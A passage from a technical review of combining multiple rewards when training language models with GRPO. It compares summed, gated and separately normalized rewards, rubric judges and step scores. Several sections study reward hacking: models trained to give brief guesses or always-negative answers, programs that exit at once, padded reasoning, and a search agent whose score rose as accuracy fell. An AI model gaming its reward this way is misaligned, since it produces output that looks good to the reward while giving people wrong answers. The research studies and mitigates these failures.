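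The same thing happened in Chinese, where 69% of the GRPO-trained model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language, which the original reward lacked, cut GRPO's share to 1.2% without a new algorithm. The judge then preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

When two rewards conflict, a model trained to balance them can also learn very little. One test paired a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO raised Llama's score on the first only from 5.26 to 5.28 and left its score on the second at 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result, but they caution against giving objectives equal influence by default when one matters more, such as safety over style.

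Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
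| Qwen2.5-3B | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Removing the division had prevented the collapse in Wang's ALFWorld experiment, but here the model never learned the format. Both results may occur because the division magnifies small differences, which helps when the differences come from a useful primitive and hurts when they come from a misleading one.

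Later comparisons don't show a consistent advantage for GDPO over GRPO. Hu and colleagues trained four coding models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. Across the seven models, GDPO's average score differed from GRPO's by −1.4 to +1.6 points, with a mean difference close to zero. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of implicit weighting, so conflicting primitives can interfere with each other.

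GRPO's divisor uses the variance of the summed reward, which is the sum of all the covariances between components, so one component on a large scale can dominate it. Another method, from Hu and colleagues, keeps the summed reward but replaces those covariances with correlations. All attempts in a group share the divisor, so the change affects how strongly each group influences training but not how its attempts rank. The method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points on average across the coding tests.

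### Lowering a weight or adding a gate

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before this training, their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 55.4% of AIME problems but exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses. GRPO reduced the share of overlong responses to 2.1% but also lowered accuracy to 50.2%. GDPO reduced them to 0.2% and 53.1%.

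They then tried lower weights on the length reward and, separately, a gate that gave this reward only to correct answers. The table gives GDPO's results on AIME.

| Length weight | Sum: accuracy | Sum: overlong | Gate: accuracy | Gate: overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

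Halving the weight in the sum barely changed the model's behaviour, even though any weight below 1 guarantees that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. Adding the gate at full weight raised accuracy by 4.6 points and made overlong responses much more common.

Comparing expected rewards suggests why. Suppose short answers to a problem are correct with probability p, long ones are correct with probability q, and the bonus for short answers has weight w. Under the sum, a short answer earns p + w on average and a long one earns q. A long answer therefore earns more only if it raises the chance of success by more than w, or 50 percentage points at w = 0.5. Under the gate, a short answer earns p(1 + w) on average and a long one still earns q, so the long answer earns more if q > p(1 + w).

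For a hard problem with p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the sum favours the short answer and the gate favours the long one at all four weights. For an easy problem with p = 0.9, both favour the short answer. This fits the results on MATH, an easier set of problems, where the gate raised the share of overlong answers only from 0.1% to 1.4%.

The accuracy gain is less certain than the change in length. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 4.6 points equals one to two problems. Across all five mathematics tests, the gate raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4% and left GRPO's at 68.3%.

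### Groups in which every attempt passes, or none does

A gate separates passing attempts from failing ones, but when every attempt in a group passes, the auxiliary primitives alone determine the ranking. Leng and colleagues give an example using GDPO, with groups of eight and equal weights for correctness and a gated auxiliary. If all eight answers are correct and one has an auxiliary score 0.01 lower than the rest, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47 before the batch rescaling. If four answers are correct with full auxiliary scores and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets −1.87, a smaller penalty than the correct answer received for a trivial flaw.

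In the CONCUR experiments, every task had a gated length reward, and writing also had a gated score from a reward model. Dropping all the gated rewards raised mathematics scores by more than seven points on every model but lowered writing scores by more than four. The CONCUR method keeps these rewards but adjusts their normalized scores as little as possible so that an attempt with a higher main score never gets a lower auxiliary score, and all attempts with a perfect main score get the same auxiliary score.

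With Qwen3-4B, this method scored 48.8 on mathematics and 68.6 on writing, compared with 41.3 and 62.3 for GDPO. The mathematics gain comes from ignoring length among correct answers, and the model's correct answers earned lower length scores after training than before. On writing, the method beat both keeping the auxiliary rewards unchanged and dropping them, though by less when a second judge model did the scoring.

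If no attempt passes, the gate stays closed and the auxiliary primitives have no effect. A designer can prevent this by lowering the threshold, but the agent may then learn only to reach it. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents to fix software bugs. The outcome reward was −2 for never submitting, −1 for submitting an empty patch, 0 for a patch that failed the tests and 10 for one that passed. Small rewards for well-formed actions counted only if the agent submitted a non-empty patch.

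With this gate, the share of attempts that ended in a submission rose from 47.6% to a peak of 93.8%, whereas adding the rewards directly reduced it to 1.4%. But the share of bugs fixed was 0.2% both before training and at every later measurement with the gate. A gate that required a correct fix would have stayed closed in almost every attempt.

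## How an easy primitive can displace the main goal

Rewarding a model for both correct answers and short answers can produce a model whose answers are mostly short and wrong. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the sum of these two primitives, then asked it for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The model answered 1, using eight tokens, but the remainder is 4. The same model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got it right.

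The problem came from adding two sound primitives when one, brevity, is much easier to achieve than the other, correctness. Li and colleagues call this multi-reward hacking, which they define as a case where the policy with the highest combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward.

### Guessing or working it out

Li and colleagues analyse a model that faces a single question and has three options. It can guess, which is always short. It can work the answer out, which is usually long. Or it can write something that earns nothing. Two numbers describe the question:

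- The compatibility η is the chance that a response is both correct and short. It is the same for guessing and for working the answer out.
- The primary success rate ρ is the chance that working it out gives a correct answer in the remaining cases.

The table uses η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

| Outcome | Sum of primitives | Guess | Work it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | η = 10% | η = 10% |
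| Correct only | 1 | 0% | (1 − η)ρ = 81% |
| Short only | 1 | 1 − η = 90% | 0% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 9% |

Guessing gives the correct answer 10% of the time, compared with 91% for working it out. But guessing earns a higher average reward, 1.10 versus 1.01.

The same comparison works for any symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same reward if the primitives swap scores. Write f(1, 0) for the reward when only the main primitive is satisfied, and so on. Guessing earns ηf(1, 1) + (1 − η)f(0, 1) on average. Working it out earns ηf(1, 1) + (1 − η)[ρf(1, 0) + (1 − ρ)f(0, 0)]. Since f(0, 1) = f(1, 0), the difference is

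(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0))

For the sum, this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. Guessing has the advantage because it always earns some reward, while working out the answer sometimes earns none.

Whether this counts as hacking depends on the true reward. If correctness is worth 0.9 and brevity 0.1, working out the answer has a true value of 0.83 and guessing has 0.19. But if ρ were only 0.1, guessing would be slightly better under the same true reward, because 0.1 × 0.9 is less than 0.1. A designer with those preferences should want the model to guess quickly on questions it can rarely solve.

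### The theorem and its assumptions

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO training on this question ends with the model always guessing, regardless of its initial behavior. The result requires η and ρ to be below 1 and a reward rule that is symmetric, never lowers the reward when a primitive is satisfied, and gives a higher reward for one satisfied primitive than for none. Because a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, guessing has a higher average advantage than working out the answer, and both have a higher average advantage than a useless response.

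Training can look successful for a long time before an easy primitive displaces the main goal. In one calculation, the model initially works out the answer 45% of the time and guesses 5% of the time. GRPO first makes working it out more common, because the model samples that approach more often and GRPO therefore reinforces it more often. The true reward rises and then falls as guessing takes over, though guessing reaches 99% only after about 10,000 updates.

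The proof assumes yes-or-no primitives, a single step, and updates that follow their average rather than vary with the sampled responses. The single-step assumption matters little for language models, because basic GRPO scores whole responses. Random sampling doesn't seem to matter much either. In one setting, Li and colleagues simulated 300 runs with sampled groups, and all of them moved toward the same option as the averaged calculation. The theorem doesn't cover graded primitives, which could behave differently.

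Two other simplifications probably matter more. One is that a guess always earns the auxiliary primitive. If an incorrect guess earned it only with probability q, the factor (1 − ρ) in the difference would become (q − ρ), and working out the answer would earn more than guessing whenever ρ was above q. So the model ends up pursuing whichever primitive it can earn more reliably.

In the table, guessing and working the problem out also have the same chance of earning both primitives, which leaves out the option of solving the problem briefly. A model that always answered within the limit and was right half the time would average 1.5 when the two primitives are summed, more than either option in the table. A real model might learn to do this before guessing becomes its main strategy.

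### What happened to language models

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. They tried two auxiliary primitives. One rewards responses under 200 tokens, and the other rewards a negative final answer, which imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The table shows pass@4, the share of 1,498 new problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts. The last row shows results for their own gate, with correctness as the main primitive.

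| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
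| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the sum of correctness and brevity as the reward, both models averaged nine tokens per response after training. The 4B model still did better than before training, probably because the untrained model averaged 497 tokens and often hit the limit. With the negative-answer primitive, almost every answer was negative, and both models did worse than before training.

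The 4B model trained on correctness plus brevity earned a higher combined reward than the model trained on correctness alone, even though it was right less often. On single attempts, it was right 20.7% of the time and its responses were always short, for an average reward of 1.21. The model trained on correctness alone was right 50.3% of the time and gave short responses 19.9% of the time, so it would have averaged 0.70 under the same reward.

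The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, because the minimum gives no reward for satisfying only the auxiliary primitive, but it still failed. With brevity, it rewards only answers that are correct and short. A bare guess by the 4B model earned this reward about 20% of the time, while the model trained on correctness alone would have earned it 12% of the time. With the negative-answer primitive, no response can earn a reward on the 95% of problems whose answer isn't negative. Groups on those problems provide no training signal, so nothing stops a habit of answering with negative numbers from spreading to them. For yes-or-no primitives, the product equals the minimum, so it would have the same problems.

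The researchers also trained both models to write programs, with an auxiliary reward for running quickly. With a limit of 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can meet, the sum reduced the 4B model's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, pass@4 fell to 0.108, and 91% of the programs exited almost immediately. The gate kept pass@4 at 0.595 with the 60-millisecond limit and 0.585 with the 3-millisecond limit. At 60 milliseconds, it also reduced the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

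Models could avoid collapse when correct short answers were possible. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a limit of 128 tokens, the model trained on the sum learned to reason briefly and kept a single-attempt accuracy of roughly 0.55 to 0.62, close to the 0.627 reached with the gate. Correctness-only training reached 0.766. Li and colleagues also tested a "soft-AND" rule, which gives exactly the same advantages as the sum when both primitives are yes-or-no, so this run effectively repeated the experiment. It collapsed into bare guesses, so chance can apparently decide whether a model learns to reason briefly or to guess.

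### Why a smaller weight may not help

The obvious remedy is to make the auxiliary primitive worth less. But suppose all eight attempts in a group are wrong and one of them is short. If brevity has weight w, that attempt scores w and the others score 0. The mean is w/8 and the standard deviation is w√7/8, so its advantage is

(w − w/8) / (w√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The weight on brevity cancels out, as it did for the single 0.1 penalty in the earlier ALFWorld example, so a short wrong answer gets the same advantage whether that weight is 0.1 or 1.

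The weight matters again once the group contains a correct answer. Here is the advantage of the short wrong answer in two groups of eight.

| Other seven attempts | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All long and wrong | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| One long and correct, six long and wrong | +1.73 | −0.08 |

A small weight is therefore least useful on hard problems. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 6.8% of single attempts right. If all the problems were equally hard, about 57% of groups would contain no correct answer, and the share is higher because difficulty varies. Only 0.7% of the model's answers were negative at first, but in groups with no correct answer, nothing outweighed them.

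In the negative-answer setting, Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for correctness-only training. For the 4B model, the 0.9/0.1 weighting prevented the collapse in this setting, but not when the auxiliary reward was for brevity.

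In the paper's simulations, when no response could earn both primitives, the safe range for the auxiliary weight shrank as difficulty increased. At ρ = 0.7, training favoured the main goal as long as the auxiliary weight was below 88% of the main weight. At ρ = 0.3, the limit fell to 21% of the main weight if the model initially worked out most of its answers. If it initially guessed most of them, even a weight of one thousandth was too large.

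Unlike the collapse under equal weights, these collapses occurred even though the better policy had the higher weighted reward. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 1.7B model that always gave negative answers earned an average reward of about 0.12, while the model trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.28. GRPO's normalization led training to the worse policy. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, then according to the theory, any auxiliary weight below ρ times the main weight is safe. Li and colleagues tested that version only with equal weights, where it usually collapsed too.

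Weights also cancel when every attempt is correct, as in 16% of the mathematics groups late in one training run by Leng and colleagues. This can be harmless or even useful. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to agree with the majority answer across its own attempts. They adjusted the reward by at most 0.05 based on statistics of the model's confidence, and show that the coefficient on this adjustment nearly cancels when all attempts agree. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was still about two points higher than without the adjustment.

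### Trust-Anchored Gating

The gate in the tables is called Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG. The primitive that gates the others is the anchor:

R = anchor × (1 + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …) / (1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Here g₁, g₂ and so on are the auxiliary primitives. If brevity is the only auxiliary primitive and λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. For the potato task with every λ equal to 1, this formula equals the earlier gate divided by four.

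In the numerical example above, working it out now earns 0.505 on average and guessing earns 0.10. Li and colleagues prove that training on this reward ends with the model always working it out, for any positive λ and any starting point, if η < 1 and ρ > 0. The proof again assumes that guessing and working it out are equally likely to earn both primitives. If a short guess is right with probability p and a long solution with probability q, the guess earns p and the solution earns q/2, so guessing earns more if it is right more than half as often as the long solution.

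To choose the anchor, TAG trains a separate copy of the model on each primitive alone for 300 steps and picks the primitive whose copy drifts least from the original. It measures drift by the reverse KL divergence per token, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely the trained copy is than the original to produce each token of the copy's own responses. Drift is large when a copy learns a shortcut that the original model almost never used. On Qwen3-1.7B, the copy trained to give negative answers scored 4.25 and the copy trained on correctness scored 0.18. Correctness became the anchor in every setting that Li and colleagues tested.

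Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't show that a primitive measures the true goal. Suppose the potato agent's replies are almost always well-formed already. Training on the format check alone would provide almost no signal, so the agent would hardly drift, and TAG could choose the format check as the anchor. A designer who knows which primitive is the main one can skip choosing an anchor this way and use the gate directly.

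The gate does reduce accuracy somewhat. With brevity, it lowered the 4B model's pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581 while making responses 44% shorter. When a group contains both short and long correct answers, the long ones can get a negative advantage. *GDEPO* (2026) notes that composite rewards in general can do this to correct answers. Changing λ doesn't help much, because λ cancels in groups where every answer is correct. When Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7B model, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%.

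The share of answers that were both short and wrong also rose, from 7% with correctness-only training to 39% with the gate, although the gate gives these answers no reward. The model may be learning to answer briefly on problems it can solve and then doing the same on harder ones. The theory treats each question separately, so it can't account for this carryover.

### What the gate gives up

When every attempt in a group fails, a gate gives no feedback, just like a plain outcome reward. A sum provides its extra feedback in these same groups, where its weights also have the least effect. A designer choosing between a sum and a gate therefore has to decide whether the auxiliary primitives should guide the agent on their own when it is failing. A reward for finding the potato probably should, because success requires finding it, but a reward for brevity shouldn't, because a failing model can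 easily become briefer without getting any closer to a correct answer.

Some rewards gate only part of the auxiliary feedback. Wang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEOGYM*, train an agent to answer questions about long videos by searching them. Their reward is

R = correct × (1 + 0.3 × evidence − 0.2 × no search) − 0.3 × cost

The evidence term measures how many of the agent's searches returned material that matches the right answer. The cost term penalises turns, blocked actions and formatting retries, even when the answer is wrong. A correct answer always scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0. But if every attempt in a group is wrong, the attempt that gave up with the smallest penalty gets the highest advantage. This is probably rare here, because supervised training had brought the agent to 58% accuracy on the benchmarks before reinforcement learning began. Accuracy then rose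 to 60%, or to 65% when the training also adapted the choice of questions.

### Conflicting results on separate normalization

MO-GRPO, which normalizes each primitive separately, collapsed in every Qwen setting Li and colleagues tested. But it had prevented a similar collapse in translation, and the closely related GDPO outperformed GRPO in NVIDIA's tests.

The tasks differed in how easily a model could satisfy both primitives. Li and colleagues set a 200-token limit on problems where correctness-only training led to answers averaging more than 300 tokens. Under the 4,000-token limit that Liu and colleagues used, their 7B model lost only about two points on AIME with GDPO. Their 1.5B model began to fail in the same way, reaching a nearly full length score within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but with GRPO it started falling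 again after about 400 steps.

Both results are consistent with the theory. The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO's advantages depend on which primitive an attempt satisfied as well as on the total. In simulations with groups of eight and ρ = 0.9, a model that mostly worked answers out drifted toward guessing under MO-GRPO only when η was below 0.18. At ρ = 0.8, the threshold was 0.49. So separate normalization can protect the main goal if the model usually succeeds at it and can often satisfy both primitives at once.

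The training methods differed too. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which in its original form discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. If their filter worked that way, it removed the groups in which only brevity would have affected the ranking of answers. Neither team's experiments separate this effect from that of the normalization. Both teams found that gating the auxiliary primitive protected accuracy more reliably than lowering its weight.

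### A search agent that stopped getting answers right

The failure can also develop slowly in a reward designed for practical use. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, gives the full history of the tool-using model mentioned earlier, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a text collection. In its summed reward, the correctness term was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the correct answer, and the grounding term measured whether the retrieved passages supported the answer.

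At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference 26.8% of the time on average. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score was about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. It was making only about one search per question. The run collapsed at step 1,302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

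Verma then multiplied all the auxiliary terms by a smooth gate:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A smooth gate helps because partly correct answers still earn some auxiliary feedback. Verma's reason for using one is that it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. If F1 is close to 0 in nearly every attempt, Verma recommends supervised training, partial credit or easier problems before adding the gate.

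This gate also removes the penalties from completely wrong answers, so a wrong answer after 20 repeated searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one. VideoGym's reward still penalizes such waste when the answer is wrong, which risks teaching a failing agent to give up early.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. In later tests, an agent trained on F1 alone collapsed by about step 600 and made far too many searches, so the auxiliary terms seem to have been useful. An agent with the auxiliary terms but no gate performed worse than the gated one but did not collapse, possibly because it also used a method that limits how quickly the policy loses variety. Verma also tested a version of separate normalization that shares the name GDPO with NVIDIA's but differs from it. Four variants failed, though one of them crashed and another ran out of memory.

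The size of these effects is uncertain. Two evaluations of the best gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not found out why they differ. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall attributed to reward hacking.

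## Primitives scored by a language model: rubrics and step scores

A program can check a mathematical answer or count an agent's searches, but it can't determine whether medical advice is sound. For open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice, designers use a second language model, called the judge, to score each response against a rubric, which lists what a good response should contain or avoid. The judge can assess each criterion separately, with the results added up, or consider the whole rubric and give one overall score.

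### One rubric per question

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. For each question, a model read a reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidosis too fast is risky, so the reference answer is about 150 mEq. The table shows how two invented answers score under the study's weights. One is the full 780 mEq with the arithmetic, and the other is only "about 150 mEq".

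| Criterion | Weight | "780", with working | "About 150" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (essential) | 1.0 | met | – |
| Recommends about 150 mEq (essential) | 1.0 | – | met |
| Explains why a partial dose comes first (important) | 0.7 | – | – |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose (important) | 0.7 | – | – |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values (important) | 0.7 | met | – |
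| Interprets the base deficit (optional) | 0.3 | met | – |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning (pitfall) | 0.9 | – | met |
| Weighted share of 5.3 | | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The risky answer scores slightly higher. Its score rises to 0.51 if a lenient judge also accepts its calculation despite the missing safer dose.

Gunjal and colleagues compared this weighted sum with an overall mark, for which the judge sees the criteria and their labels and rates the response from 1 to 10. The overall mark lets the judge treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but it doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria. They used both rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The overall mark gave the best results. Compared with training on marks from a judge without a rubric, it raised the model's scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations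 with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well than writing a rubric for each one.

A further experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others. Every reward in the table is an overall mark.

| What the judge sees | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
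| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as the reference answer itself, and a rubric written from the reference answer helped more. The labels mattered less, and in another comparison removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls instead left the score unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at anticipating which mistakes a policy will make.

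For the main HealthBench results, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's errors would also have scored well on the test. The multiple-choice results don't depend on a judge in this way, and the gain there was smaller.

### Checklists, and rubrics that change during training

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses yes-or-no checklists to teach models to follow instructions. To write a checklist, a model looks at responses of varying quality and lists the ways they could fail. A 72-billion-parameter judge then scores the response on each item 25 times from 0 to 100, and the method averages the scores. When a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a response contains the letter R three times, the method averages the program's result with the judge's score.

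The method uses the weighted totals to choose the better of two responses, and the policy trains on these pairs. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training on the same judge's marks without a checklist lowered it to 76.1%. Training with one specialized reward model produced a score nearly as high as the checklists did, at 83.5%, but lowered scores on a test of formatting instructions, while the checklists raised them.

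In early experiments, some models wrote an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. A criterion with the maximum weight was therefore added to every checklist. It required the response to address the request directly, without irrelevant material.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of repair. It trains an 8-billion-parameter policy to search the web and write long reports with citations. Before training, another model searches for each question and writes an initial rubric from what it finds. During training, that model compares the policy's latest reports and adds criteria for new strengths and common faults. For example, if the policy starts copying sources word for word to improve its citation score, a new criterion can penalize copying.

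The method drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, since it can't affect their ranking, and keeps the ones whose scores vary most. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. In a separate comparison, changing the rubrics during training added at most 2 points over keeping the initial ones, although the gap was still widening. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the search-based rubrics themselves.

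A strong judge wasn't essential. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote the rubrics and judged the reports, 1,000 training steps added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT-4.1 models in those roles.

### Scoring each step of the reasoning

A rubric usually scores a finished response, whereas a process reward scores each step and can show where a solution goes wrong. The step scores typically come from a model trained on labelled steps. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes two ways to get these labels. People can mark every step, as they did for the PRM800K dataset, or a program can complete the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. The survey cites evidence that the automatic labels are often worse than human ones.

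Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward, which favours longer solutions. If every sound step earns 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5, and the same solution padded to 20 steps earns 18.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of step scores with their minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. A model can no longer gain reward by padding its response, because an extra step can't raise the minimum. The table shows the paper's example of a nine-step response that ends in a wrong answer. The first three steps plan the solution and the last six carry it out.

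| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum | Smoothed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
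| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

With the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, no step gains from a wrong answer. The last column is the version that Cheng and colleagues use in practice. It multiplies each score by a weight and then sums the results as usual:

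rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Lower scores get larger weights, and as T approaches zero, only the worst step counts. In the example, where T = 1, the first error gets the largest penalty.

In the experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost immediately, while training with the minimum matched the accuracy of training with correctness rewards in about 30% as many training steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B combined the step scores with a 10% share of correctness rewards and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests.

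The minimum didn't remove every way to exploit the step scores. Some models wrote only one step, or none, and Cheng and colleagues had to change the baseline in the advantage to prevent one-step responses. Training could also collapse within five updates when the answer checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct.

### When correct answers stop teaching

Judged scores can also help when a program can already check the answer. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, using groups of eight answers. When only correct answers were rewarded, groups whose answers were all right or all wrong became more common during training, so the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. The paper calls this signal exhaustion. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0%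 by step 1,090.

They then tried a judge's score as the only reward. The judge had a reference solution and gave 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for minor problems and 1 for fully correct reasoning. Accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. After that, responses grew rapidly because long answers scored better even when they were wrong. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judged score reached its maximum. Responses had grown to about 6,500 tokens, and the model eventually wrote memorized filler unrelated to the question.

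Gating the reward by multiplying correctness by the judged score prevented the collapse, but the best accuracy was 46.7%, barely higher than with training on correctness alone.

PAPO, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, normalizes the two scores separately and adds them:

A = (advantage for correctness among all answers) + (advantage for the judged score among correct answers)

The second part is 0 for wrong answers and for the only correct answer in a group. The table shows the advantages in a group of four.

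| Answer | Judged score | Correctness only | Product | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and rigorous | 1 | +1.00 | +1.51 | +2.00 |
| Correct with a minor flaw | 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | not used | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Wrong | not used | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, compared with 46.3% when only correctness was rewarded, and was still improving when the correctness-only run had begun to decline. The share of answers with zero advantage stayed at about 44%. Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO scored higher in 28 of 30 comparisons. Three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B differed by less than one point on OlympiadBench, so chance is unlikely to explain a five-point gain.

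The difference in results between the product and PAPO has to come from groups with both correct and incorrect answers, where the product leaves less distance between good and mediocre correct answers, as in the table. Tan and colleagues attribute the product's weak results partly to groups in which every answer is correct, but in those groups the product equals the judged score, so it produces the same advantages as PAPO.

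Restricting the judged score to correct answers helped, but less than separating the two scores. Normalizing the judged score over all answers, with wrong ones set to zero, still gave 49.6%. In groups of eight, PAPO always gives a correct answer a higher advantage than a wrong one, though the correct answer's advantage can be negative. In larger groups, a correct answer can get a lower advantage than a wrong one. If 8 of 16 answers are correct and the judge faults only one of those 8, that answer gets −1.65 and the wrong answers get −1.

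The quality of the judged score also mattered. Replacing it with random scores did worse than using correctness alone. Rewarding length among correct answers briefly raised accuracy to 47.0% before it fell to 40.5%. A larger judge with a five-level scale raised PAPO's result to 54.7%. On 500 responses, the default judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 91% of the time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, likewise treats rubric rewards as a complement to checkable ones, because correctness alone doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

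### Judged steps for coding agents

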